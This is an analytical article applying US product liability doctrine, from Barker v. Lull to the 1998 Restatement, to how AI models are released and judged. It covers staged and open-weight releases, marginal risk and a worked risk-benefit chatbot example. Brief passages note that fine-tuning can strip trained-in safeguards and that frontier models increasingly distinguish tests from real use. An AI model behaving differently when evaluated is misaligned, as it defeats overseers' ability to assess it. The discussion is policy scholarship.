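# Judging AI models as inherently defective versus judging how they are deployed

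## What is the difference between judging a model and judging its deployment?

An AI model is a trained neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers. A developer, government or outside laboratory assessing a model's safety may conclude that it is too dangerous for anyone to supply, or that it is dangerous only when used by certain users, for certain purposes or without certain protections. Courts have faced much the same choice about guns, drugs, asbestos and cars for about sixty years in product liability, the law of injuries that products cause.

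The difference is easiest to see when one model is released in several ways. In June 2026, Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the public with filters and to a small group of cybersecurity defenders with some of those filters lifted (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally published the model for anyone to download. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly the developer's own description of its caution.

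If an assessor calls such a model "unsafe", the meaning depends on how the model is made available. For the public service, the word would refer to the model and its filters together, and if a filter misses some class of requests, the developer can fix the filter without changing the model. For the specialists, the developer has left out some filters on purpose, so "unsafe" would have to mean that these recipients might misuse the model or fail to keep it secure. The free download has no filter to inspect and no list of recipients, so "unsafe" has to cover whatever anybody could get out of the model after altering its weights. Tse and colleagues describe this difference as one between a model's capability "as deployed" and "as released".

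### From the weights to the end use

The numbers are the model's weights, and nobody writes them by hand. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how US injury law applies to AI developers, describes how training produces them. The weights start at more or less random values. A learning algorithm feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this across much of the text on the internet. The resulting model can do little besides predict text.

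Developers then train the model further, a step called fine-tuning. They give it examples of good answers, or reward answers that get high scores from a second model trained on human judgements. These methods can make a model more useful, and they can also make it refuse to advise on building weapons. Such safeguards are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. But Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed them.

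Developers also add safeguards outside the model. They write a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), run classifiers (separate AI programs that detect and block suspicious requests), keep logs and employ people to review them. A copy of the model's weights includes none of these safeguards. The model, its tools, its user interface and these safeguards together make up a system.

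A deployment also includes the conditions of access, such as who may use the system, what checks they must pass first, and whether anyone can cut them off. In a closed release, users can reach the model only through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights. Structured access is between the two. For example, trusted researchers might receive the weights while the public gets only the API.

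The last layer is the end use, which can change the danger even when the technology stays the same. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it moves among frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers would limit the force it can apply on contact. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

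Control over these layers depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Layer | Closed release | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Safeguards trained into the weights | Developer, though customers who fine-tune through the API may weaken them | Developer installs them; any holder can remove them |
| Safeguards around the model | Developer, and deployers who build services on it | Whoever runs the copy |
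| Access | Developer | Nobody, once copies circulate |
| End use | Deployer and user, whom the developer can cut off | Deployer and user |

The closed column describes powers that developers have but do not always use well. Ramakrishnan calls the protections of closed release "decidedly imperfect" but still substantial.

### Withdrawal, restriction and redesign

Judging a model to be defective means concluding that no way of deploying it would be acceptable. The remedy is for the developer to withhold it or stop serving it, or for a government to ban its supply. If the objection is to a deployment, the model can remain available with limits on who uses it, for what purposes, or in what settings. For example, a developer might give access only to verified security professionals, or keep a chatbot away from children.

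Tse and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three zones. A model in the green zone can have a full open release. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, only to vetted researchers, or through an API while considering whether to publish the weights. A red-zone finding suspends release until someone has evaluated the model again. If that finding comes after publication, release can no longer be suspended, and Tse and colleagues can only point to measures by the rest of society.

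Redesign falls between withdrawal and restriction. The developer changes the product and then supplies the changed version. As with a ban, nobody should receive the present version, but as with a restriction, a usable product stays available. The developer can make changes at any layer it controls, such as removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, retraining the model to decline certain requests, or adding a classifier.

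Each change has limits and drawbacks. A model that never learned some dangerous fact can still use it if a user supplies it. Ramakrishnan points out that training a model not to help start a pandemic will unavoidably limit its use in legitimate biology. So a bad test result rarely determines which remedy to choose. If testers get a chatbot to write working attack code, one assessor may ask for a better filter, another for an identity check and a third for withdrawal, even if they all accept the result.

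### What a product claim is

Someone injured by a product can sue its maker or seller for compensation under tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injuries. To win, they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of Thomas Jenner, who drove his car into a family's bicycle shop. Nothing suggests that the car malfunctioned, so the rules on defective products would not help the shop's owners, whatever the damage.

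US courts generally sort defects into the three kinds described in the 1998 products volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law that does not bind judges.

- **A manufacturing defect** is a departure from the maker's own plan, like a hairline crack that makes one soda bottle explode.
- **A design defect** lies in the plan itself, so every unit has it. Most courts look for it by some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits.
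- **A warning defect** consists in missing or inadequate instructions or warnings about dangers that users would not notice for themselves.

Whether a defect is classed as a manufacturing defect or a design defect can decide a case. In 1999 the rear axle assembly of Tiburicio Ledesma's nearly new Ford truck came apart in a crash. Ledesma blamed a manufacturing defect, Ford blamed the crash, and a jury awarded Ledesma $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a departure from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, they might have held Ford liable for the truck's design without the proof Texas law requires that a safer alternative design existed. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook, reprints the opinion.

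Every faithful copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a complaint about a model is rarely a complaint about one bad unit. Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious misbehaviour would count as a manufacturing defect. The category of design defect doesn't fit perfectly either. A system prompt that tells a chatbot to please its user is clearly a design choice, but a harmful tendency that emerged in training and that the developer's tests missed is harder to call one, because training finds the weights and no engineer specifies them.

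### Strict liability and negligence

Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents. The jury looks at the defendant's conduct, and the defendant pays if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the jury looks at the product instead. The American Law Institute endorsed strict liability for defective products in 1965, in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. That section applies even where the seller "has exercised all possible care".

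Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reasons that persuaded courts to adopt strict liability. Manufacturers are best placed to test their goods, they can spread the cost of accidents through prices or insurance, and an injured customer has great difficulty proving what went wrong inside a factory. These reasons were strongest for manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that explodes. When plaintiffs began to challenge designs and warnings, most courts moved to tests much like negligence, so product liability is fully strict mainly for manufacturing defects.

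For AI, the two rules roughly match the two verdicts. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with a very useful unreleased model that could do catastrophic harm and that no safeguard can make safe. The developer gives access to a private party who clearly lacks the competence to use it safely, and disaster follows. On this analysis, the model has no defect, and the fault lies in handing it over, which falls under negligence. Negligence also covers a human reviewer who overlooks an obvious pattern of misuse. The match is imperfect because a design claim can also cover a whole system, including its filters and prompts. Product liability also applies only to sale and commercial distribution, which excludes theft of weights and a developer's private use of its own model. US law has also not settled whether software is a "product".

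### Judging after an injury and before a release

A court starts with an injured person and a sequence of events, while a safety assessment usually has to estimate what a whole population of users, some of them hostile, will do. Medicines go through both kinds of judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews trial data before a drug goes on sale. Lawsuits later expose hazards that the trials missed, because by then far more people, and more varied people, have taken the drug. Sharkey wants the same combination for AI.

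The way courts judge products applies to assessing models more than the difference in timing suggests. Under the 1998 Restatement, whether a product is defective depends on its condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and claims about design and warnings concern foreseeable risks. Judge and jury must therefore ask what the maker could have foreseen at release and what it could reasonably have changed. An assessor asks the same questions before release. A finding of defective design also has implications for every unit, even though the court is considering only one injury.

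Before any harm has occurred, there is no causation to prove and the usual remedy, money, does not apply. The assessor can prevent the harm but has less evidence to work from. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities may become known only after release, and Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Lawsuits can also distort how developers test and release their models. A company has a reason not to look for evidence of danger, because future plaintiffs could use it. The victim of a cyberattack will struggle to prove that the attacker used a particular downloaded model, whereas an API can keep a log. Requiring proof of causation therefore makes developers less likely to be held liable if they offer models for download, which is the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan would base AI liability mainly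 on negligence, while Sharkey prefers product liability, but both also want government review before release.

### Marginal risk

Any judgement before release needs a baseline, which is what people could already do without the product. Marginal risk is the risk the product adds to that baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to models with public weights, comparing them with closed models and older technology such as web search.

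Suppose 1,000 untrained people attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure. 10 succeed using textbooks and a search engine, and 12 succeed if they can also use the model. The model's marginal risk is 2 in 1,000, and 10 people would still succeed if it were withdrawn. If a rival model that anyone can download already raises the number to 12, the new model's marginal risk is zero.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the comparison. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers compared them with existing closed models and three open-weight ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they gave marginal risk, the harm a release adds, more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. Such measurements are still scarce. Kapoor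 and colleagues reviewed past studies of seven common kinds of misuse and found that they mostly did not assess marginal risk clearly. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the marginal risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

Each release also raises the baseline by adding to what people can already do, which makes the comparison easier for the next model. Tse and colleagues warn that small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one, and they ask developers to review the total periodically.

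## How does product liability decide that a design is defective?

Whether a design is legally defective, like how much marginal risk it poses, depends on what the product is compared with. Since 1965, US courts have compared a product's safety with what buyers expect, its risks with its benefits, and its design with safer alternatives. States still differ over which comparison to use and who bears the burden of proof.

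### What an ordinary consumer expects

Section 402A, the 1965 strict liability rule that the CALI textbook reprints, covers products "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". It applies only if the seller is in the business of selling such products and the product reaches the user without substantial change.

Under the official comments, an "unreasonably dangerous" product must be more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what people in the community generally know. Courts call this the consumer expectations test. Its drafters wanted to protect sellers of things like sugar, butter and liquor, whose health risks are common knowledge, so good whiskey is not defective just because it makes some people drunk.

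Applied to designs, the test can excuse a maker simply because its product looks dangerous. *Luque v. McLean* (1972) involved a power lawn mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could still find the mower defective, as it recalled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). The court did not want the public's low opinion of a product to reduce the maker's responsibility.

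Buyers may also have no expectations at all. John Wade, a law professor, made this point in "On the Nature of Strict Tort Liability for Products" (1973): often a consumer "would have no idea how safe the product could be made". Wade proposed that courts consider seven factors instead:

1. how useful and desirable the product is, to its user and to the public
2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would probably be
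3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive
5. whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
6. how aware of the danger users are likely to be, from common knowledge, from its obviousness or from warnings
7. whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or through insurance

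What consumers know is still a factor here, but only one of several. The factors also address different kinds of questions. A safer substitute may be a different product altogether, while the fourth factor concerns a better version of the same product. Insurance is unrelated to how dangerous the product is. Wade didn't assign weights to the factors, so two juries could accept the same facts and disagree about whether a design is defective. The list has still lasted, and the New Jersey Courts credit it in their model jury instructions.

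### *Barker v. Lull* and the burden of proof

In August 1970 Ray Barker took over a high-lift loader on a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz because its regular driver had not turned up. He had driven it only a few times. The machine weighed about 17,000 pounds and could lift a load 32 feet. Barker was raising lumber on a steep slope when other workers thought they saw the load tip and shouted to him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him.

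Barker's experts told the jury that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine). The defence answered that nobody should have used the loader on such terrain, that no competing loader of similar height had outriggers, and that seat belts would slow a driver's escape. The trial judge told the jurors they could find a defect only if the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The jury found for the defence, ten to two.

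The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment because jurors might have taken the instruction to mean that a loader could not be defective if it was no more dangerous than people expected. The words "intended use" were also too narrow, because a maker must allow for uses it can reasonably foresee. For a chatbot, those would include many uses its developer never intended.

The court then gave injured people two ways to prove a defective design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California courts call the second test the risk-benefit test, a form of the risk-utility test.

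Unusually, the second route puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The judges reasoned that the important evidence is technical, such as whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, and that the manufacturer knows far more about these matters than the victim.

The California Trial Lawyers Association, which supported Barker, objected to any weighing of risks and benefits because it thought this would bring negligence back into strict liability, which is meant to apply without it. The court replied that in many design cases nobody can avoid weighing them. For example, moving a car's fuel tank might prevent one explosion but create a greater danger in more common accidents. The weighing would still differ from negligence, because jurors would judge the product with hindsight.

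California's standard jury instruction for this test is number 1204. The law firm Bisnar Chase sets out its five named factors for prospective clients, and they follow *Barker* closely:

- the gravity of the potential harm
- the likelihood that the harm would occur
- the feasibility of a safer alternative design when the maker produced the product
- the cost of that alternative
- its disadvantages

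Three of the five factors concern an alternative design. The list omits Wade's questions about users' awareness and about insurance, although jurors may consider other relevant factors. Lawyers for injured people tend to find this test harder to win under, even though the maker bears the burden of proof. *Products-liability jury instructions* in Plaintiff Magazine describes it as "a tougher path to a plaintiff's verdict" than the consumer expectations test, under which jurors can rely on their own experience.

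### When everyday experience runs out

That easier route raised the question of which products jurors know well enough to judge. In 1982 the same court allowed a claim by Campbell, a bus passenger who was thrown from her seat in a sharp turn and had no grab bar within reach. She showed the jury photographs of the bus but called no expert. Most people have ridden a bus, so the jurors could decide how safe one should be.

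In January 1984, another car skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro. The Camaro's front wheel broke loose and struck the floor beneath her feet, and both her ankles broke. At trial, engineers, metallurgists and biomechanics experts argued about the weld, the bracket, the frame and the force of the crash. The judge nevertheless told the jury that it could rely on ordinary consumer expectations to decide whether the design was defective, and the jury awarded her $1.65 million. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that the judge should not have given that instruction in such a complex case, but it let the award stand because the mistake had not harmed General Motors' case.

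Since *Soule*, plaintiffs in California can use the consumer expectations test only where users' everyday experience shows that a design failed to meet minimum assumptions about safety. Experts may not tell jurors what an ordinary consumer expects. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), the California Court of Appeal quoted the first of these rules and refused to apply the test to an air bag because few people have everyday experience of air bags going off.

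Misuse does not necessarily defeat a claim under the test. The current instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), covers products "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". European law still defines a defect mainly by the safety people are entitled to expect. For chatbots, much will depend on whether judges see them as more like a bus seat or a wheel bracket.

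### A reasonable alternative design

In 1998 the American Law Institute largely abandoned consumer expectations as a separate test for designs. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that, to win, an injured person must prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident.

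This reverses the burden that *Barker* put on the maker. Section 2(b) also counts only foreseeable risks, while a California jury judges with hindsight. If a chatbot worsened a rare psychiatric condition in a way that no reasonable developer could have predicted, a California jury could count that harm against the design, but a court applying section 2(b) would not.

New Jersey's rule falls between the two. The maker has a complete defence if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. If such an alternative existed, the New Jersey Courts instruct jurors to decide whether it was reasonable and whether the product was reasonably safe without it.

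Section 2(b) remains controversial, partly because it requires plaintiffs, who have the least access to the maker's engineering, to propose a better design. Sharkey calls it "especially demanding" and says courts have not widely adopted it. Even in states that do not require an alternative design, plaintiffs usually have good reason to offer one, because without it a jury has little to weigh against the maker's claim that the danger was unavoidable.

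### The balance as a formula

The weighing can be written as a short formula, although juries do not receive it in this form. A design fails if

**C + U < H(present) − H(alternative)**

- **C** is what the alternative would add to the cost of making and running the product.
- **U** is the usefulness that the alternative would lose.
- **H** is the expected harm under each design. To find it, multiply the probability of each kind of harm by its severity, and add up the results.

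The right-hand side is the expected harm that the alternative design would prevent, minus any new harm it would create. If seat belts would trap loader drivers as often as they saved them, the right-hand side would be zero. The alternative must be feasible before the two sides can be compared, because a design that nobody could build has no cost or expected harm to measure.

The formula comes from negligence law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction on negligent products, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), jurors balance much the same things but consider only what the maker knew or should have known.

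The formula compares the product's design with an alternative design. It leaves out the product's total benefit because the alternative would keep most of it. So a very useful product can be defective because it lacks a cheap fix, and a dangerous product of little use can pass if nothing would make it safer. The factors in *Barker* also point towards comparing designs, although its wording, that a design's benefits must outweigh its dangers, could suggest comparing the product with having no product at all. Holding a product defective when no safer version exists would be category liability, which courts have seldom accepted.

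William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road, went over a cliff and became quadriplegic. Toyota offered electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, only as an option on the truck. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018), the Supreme Court of California described expert evidence that making it standard would have cost about $300 to $350 per truck. Suppose an injury like Kim's counts as a loss of $10 million, an invented figure. At $325 per truck, the feature's cost would equal the loss it avoided if it prevented one such injury for about every 31,000 trucks.

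The jury found no defect, but the verdict does not show how the jurors would have weighed these costs and benefits, because Toyota also argued that stability control would not have prevented the crash. The appeal was about Toyota's evidence that no competitor fitted stability control as standard to its pickups. The court allowed such evidence where competitors' choices reflect real research and experience in balancing safety, cost and function. It would not allow a manufacturer to use the evidence simply to show that it was no worse than its competitors, since a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a safety measure. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose competitors all lack a particular filter.

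### A worked example

An imaginary chatbot has 10 million users. Each year it brings them benefits worth $1,000 million, after running costs, and causes 20 serious harms. We value each harm at $10 million, so the harms total $200 million a year.

The developer could redesign it with better detection of users in distress and stricter limits on some conversations. The redesign would prevent 14 of the 20 harms, or $140 million in harm, and would cost $50 million a year in money and lost usefulness. The present design fails the test because the redesign would cost less than the harm it would prevent.

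The present chatbot can also be compared with no chatbot at all. If users have no substitute, withdrawing it would prevent all $200 million of harm but lose $1,000 million of benefit, so it passes. If a harmless rival could give them $900 million of the same benefit, withdrawal would lose only $100 million, and the chatbot would fail. The availability of substitutes, which Wade asks about, can therefore determine whether a product should stay on the market.

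The developer could also stop serving some of its users. Suppose minors receive $50 million of the benefit and suffer 10 of the 20 harms. Barring them would prevent $100 million of harm and lose $50 million of benefit, so their use of the present design fails a test that weighs harm against benefit.

After the redesign, six harms remain, and three of them fall on minors. Barring minors would now prevent only $30 million of harm. If the cost of the redesign is spread evenly across the benefits, minors still gain $47.5 million a year, so their use passes.

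| Option | Benefit after costs ($m) | Remaining harm ($m) | Net benefit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present design for everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present design, minors barred | 950 | 100 | 850 |
| Redesign for everyone | 950 | 60 | 890 |
| Redesign, minors barred | 902.5 | 30 | 872.5 |

Barring minors improves on the present chatbot but makes the redesigned one worse. An assessor who considers the ban first will adopt it, then find that the redesign is worth adding even if only adults use the chatbot. Unless someone reconsiders the ban, the result is $17.5 million a year worse than redesign alone. An assessor should therefore test possible redesigns first, then compare any ban or limit on use with the best available design. If no redesign were possible, barring minors would be the best option in the table.

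### Where the numbers become fragile

The redesign passes because it prevents 14 harms, and it would break even at five. If it prevented only four and nothing else in the example changed, it would avoid $40 million of harm at a cost of $50 million, and the present design would no longer be defective.

Before release, the developer may be unable to tell four from 14. The chatbot harms two users in a million each year, so a year-long trial with 10,000 users has an expected 0.02 harms, and the developer would very probably see none. But a trial with no harms is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million users would suffer 3,000 serious harms a year, valued at $30 billion, and the chatbot would fail even when compared with withdrawing it. A car maker can at least run crash tests and study accidents involving similar cars, but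 experience with older AI models is a weaker guide when a new one can do things they could not.

With evidence this thin, the burden of proof can decide the case. Suppose the experts agree only that the redesign would prevent between 3 and 14 harms. In California the developer would lose, because it could not prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under section 2(b) the injured person would lose, because they could not prove that the alternative was worth its cost. A government reviewing a model before release must likewise decide whether the developer has to show that the model is acceptable or officials have to show that it is not.

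The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a design's dangers. *Barker*'s rule partly offsets a company's incentive not to look for danger, since a developer that has to justify its design needs evidence to do so. Sharkey also quotes a court that held that manufacturers have a duty to test their products as part of determining whether the risks outweigh the benefits. But the injured person must still prove that the design caused the harm, which is harder if the developer has never investigated the question.

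Catastrophic risks can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose the chatbot might also help someone cause a $1 trillion disaster, and the redesign does nothing to prevent it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million. Total expected harm from the present design rises to $300 million, but keeping the chatbot is still better than withdrawing it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, and withdrawal is better than keeping either design. No record of past disasters would let an assessor choose confidently between those two probabilities, so the verdict on the whole product would depend on a guess. Only the risk that the chatbot adds counts, so withdrawal would prevent much less harm if another model could help the attacker equally well.

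A loader lifts things, and a jury can roughly estimate how useful that is. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, have many unrelated uses. Ramakrishnan lists programming, scientific research and customer service among the jobs they have begun to do. If a jury weighs the total benefit of all uses against the total harm, the benefit to programmers can offset harm to teenagers, even if the developer could serve one group without the other. Judging each use separately avoids this, as it did for minors in the example.

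But a separate verdict helps only if the deployer can identify the group in advance and exclude it at a reasonable cost. The example treated age checks as free. If they cost adults $60 million a year in money and inconvenience, barring minors from the present chatbot would cost $110 million, including the $50 million in benefits that minors would lose, and would prevent $100 million of harm. The ban's costs would then exceed the harm it prevented, even though the chatbot does minors twice as much harm as good.

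Harm to bystanders raises a problem that better measurement would not solve. The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so convenience for millions of users can outweigh injuries to a few people who never chose the product. If all 20 harms fell on cyberattack victims who had never used the chatbot, the total would be the same. Someone who thought a dollar of harm to outsiders should count for more than five dollars of benefit to users would withdraw the present chatbot, while someone who counted a dollar of each equally would keep it. The consumer expectations test is also a poor guide here, because the victims are not the consumers whose expectations set the standard.

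Outsiders can also benefit, for example when a researcher uses a model to find a treatment. *Barker* allows jurors to consider an alternative design's disadvantages "to the product and to the consumer", and does not mention the public. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. Whether a jury counts these benefits could reverse the verdict on withdrawal. If $850 million of the chatbot's $1,000 million benefit went to people who never used it, and a jury left that out, the remaining $150 million would be less than the $200 million of harm.

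## Has the law condemned whole products, or only some uses of them?

Courts have seldom accepted category liability, but in the 1980s the highest courts of New Jersey, Maryland and Louisiana each let injured people sue without identifying a safer version of the product. Each state's legislature reversed most of the ruling within four years.

### Pools, pistols and asbestos

In May 1974 Gary O'Brien, aged 23, arrived uninvited at the Henry family's home and dived into their above-ground swimming pool, which held about three and a half feet of water. His outstretched hands slid apart on the vinyl lining, and his head hit the bottom. A decal on the outer wall read "DO NOT DIVE" in letters about half an inch high. O'Brien argued that vinyl was too slippery for such a pool, but his own expert knew of no above-ground pool with any other lining. The manufacturer's expert thought the slipperiness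 made the pool safer, because a diver's arms could glide along the bottom. The trial judge let the jurors consider only the warning. They put 85% of the fault on O'Brien, so under New Jersey law he recovered nothing.

In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey gave O'Brien a new trial but did not rule that pools were defective. The majority held that jurors could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even if no other lining existed. Some products, they wrote, are "so dangerous and of such little use" that the maker should pay for the injuries, and that cost might persuade it to stop selling them. Justice Schreiber, dissenting in part, would have cleared any design that had an adequate warning and no known alternative. The majority answered that under that rule manufacturers could avoid liability with a label, however many people their products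 killed.

Olen Kelley was working in a grocery store when a robber shot him in the chest with a Rohm revolver. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985), the Supreme Court of Maryland refused to treat handguns in general as defective, because a gun that fires where someone points it has worked as its maker intended. The judges compared it to a car, which is defective if its fuel tank explodes in a rear-end collision but not because a driver runs down pedestrians with it. Maryland law also allowed people to carry handguns for certain purposes, and holding makers liable for every handgun would have contradicted that policy.

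The judges then made a separate rule for "Saturday Night Specials", which are cheap, short-barrelled handguns that are easy to hide but too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or self-defence. The court concluded that their makers knew or ought to have known that buyers would use them mainly for crime. Everyone in the chain of sale, from maker to shop, would be strictly liable if a criminal shot an innocent person with one. So the court condemned a category of product, but only for the harm done by one use of it.

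The court admitted that the category had no clear definition. Jurors would have to consider barrel length, price, materials, accuracy and other features. A small, high-quality handgun would not count, because plain-clothes police officers need one. The federal court hearing Kelley's case would have to decide whether his revolver belonged in the category.

Louisiana's rule was the broadest. The Supreme Court of Louisiana adopted it in *Halphen v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (1986), a case brought by the widow of Samuel Halphen, who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. She blamed asbestos products sold by Johns-Manville. Under the rule, a product was "unreasonably dangerous per se" if a reasonable person would conclude that its actual danger outweighed its usefulness, even if the maker could not have discovered the danger or designed a safer product.

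The majority pointed out that Louisiana already made dog owners pay for a dog's first bite, and tree owners pay when hidden disease brought a tree down. Under its rule, lawyers would also no longer need experts to argue about what scientists knew in a given year. Justice Marcus, dissenting, thought it unfair to hold a company liable for a danger that no research at the time could have revealed. The same dispute could arise over an AI model with a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. The developer could still be liable under *Halphen*, though Marcus would have allowed the developer a complete defence.

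### What the legislatures kept

By the mid-1980s, according to New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020), concern for consumers had begun to give way to worry about the burden on manufacturers. The state's Products Liability Act of 1987 introduced the defence for products with no feasible alternative design. That removed most of *O'Brien*, but the legislature left an exception, which New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999) sets out for trial judges. The defence fails if the judge finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that all three of these conditions hold:

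- the product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous
- ordinary users cannot be expected to know its risks, or it threatens serious injury to other people
- it has little or no usefulness

A state senate committee expected such findings only in extraordinary cases, such as a deadly toy for young children or a product marketed for dangerous crimes. A garden pool would be very unlikely to qualify. The exception also leaves the Act's other defences in place. The most significant of these, according to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), protects makers when the harm comes from an inherent characteristic that ordinary users recognise. The maker of a gun that fired normally could therefore escape liability even if a judge thought the gun useless.

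In 1988 Maryland's legislature abolished the strict liability that the court had imposed for criminal shootings, but the same law set up a board to list the handguns that dealers could sell. The board considers concealability, accuracy, quality and usefulness for legitimate purposes, much the same features that the court had wanted jurors to weigh. Opponents forced a referendum, and voters kept the law.

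*Kelley*'s other holding, that a working gun is not defective, has lasted. In *Melissa M. Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Company, Inc* (2001), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland rejected a claim by a mother whose three-year-old son had shot himself, and the state's highest court agreed the next year. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over criminal misuse.

Louisiana's Products Liability Act, which took effect on 1 September 1988, replaced the "per se" category with a closed list of claims, and a design claim now requires an alternative design. The old law still governed claims that arose earlier, so the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994) still listed the category. Even under the old law, a "per se" claim could fail. In *Anthony J. Valenti v. Surgiteck-Flash Medical Engineering Corp* (1989), the Fifth Circuit upheld a trial judge's decision to set aside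 a jury verdict for Valenti on such a claim.

### How wide is the category?

The American Law Institute sided with the legislatures in its 1998 Restatement. Comment d to section 2 names alcoholic drinks, firearms and above-ground swimming pools as widely used products that courts should not find defective merely because they are dangerous. The inclusion of pools is a fairly direct response to *O'Brien*. Under the comment, an injured person must prove a manufacturing defect, a better design or an inadequate warning, while legislatures and agencies decide whether people should be able to buy such products at all.

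Comment e allows a narrow exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which have so little social value and are so dangerous that a court might find them defective even without a safer alternative. Its example is a toy gun that shoots hard rubber pellets fast enough to injure a child. If the category is toy guns, then guns that shoot water or ping-pong balls are alternatives, and the ordinary test applies. But if the category is *realistic* toy guns, no safer gun would be a substitute, because buyers want the hard pellets that cause the injuries. A court needs the exception only in this second case, and it would ask whether any reasonable person who knew the facts would let a child use the gun.

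The same choice arises with an AI model that can write working attack code. If the category is programming assistants, a model that writes ordinary software and declines to write attacks is an alternative design. If the category is models that find and exploit security flaws, the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same, so no alternative exists. A court could then find the model defective only under the exception, and it probably would not, because people who defend computer systems have a legitimate use for the model. Ramakrishnan cites comment e for the point that, when no alternative design exists, courts seldom find a product defective unless its social value is very low. A general-purpose model that does useful work in dozens of professions has far more social value than that.

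### Can a court judge a whole product?

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who later drafted the 1998 Restatement, made the best-known case against category liability in *Closing the American Products Liability Frontier* (1991). Their main objection was that courts are poorly suited to judging whole categories of products. A jury can compare two versions of a loader because the relevant facts mostly concern one machine. To decide whether society would be better off without motorcycles, a jury would have to predict what riders would use instead and how those substitutes would injure people, and each prediction depends on others. The court hears two parties argue about one accident, and it cannot commission research or set up a licensing scheme. It would also have to decide which products belong to the category.

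Carl Bogus replied in *War on the Common Law* (1995) that a court awarding damages makes the maker pay for the harm rather than banning the product. The price rises, and buyers decide whether they still want it. Bogus also doubted that legislatures were the neutral experts their defenders described, since industries lobby them heavily. If a court misjudges a product category, the legislature can overrule it.

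Ellen Wertheimer attacked the alternative-design requirement in *The Smoke Gets in Their Eyes* (1994) because it protects the makers of dangerous products that cannot be made safer. Cigarettes were her main example. She saw no reason why a test that weighs risks against benefits should not apply to such products.

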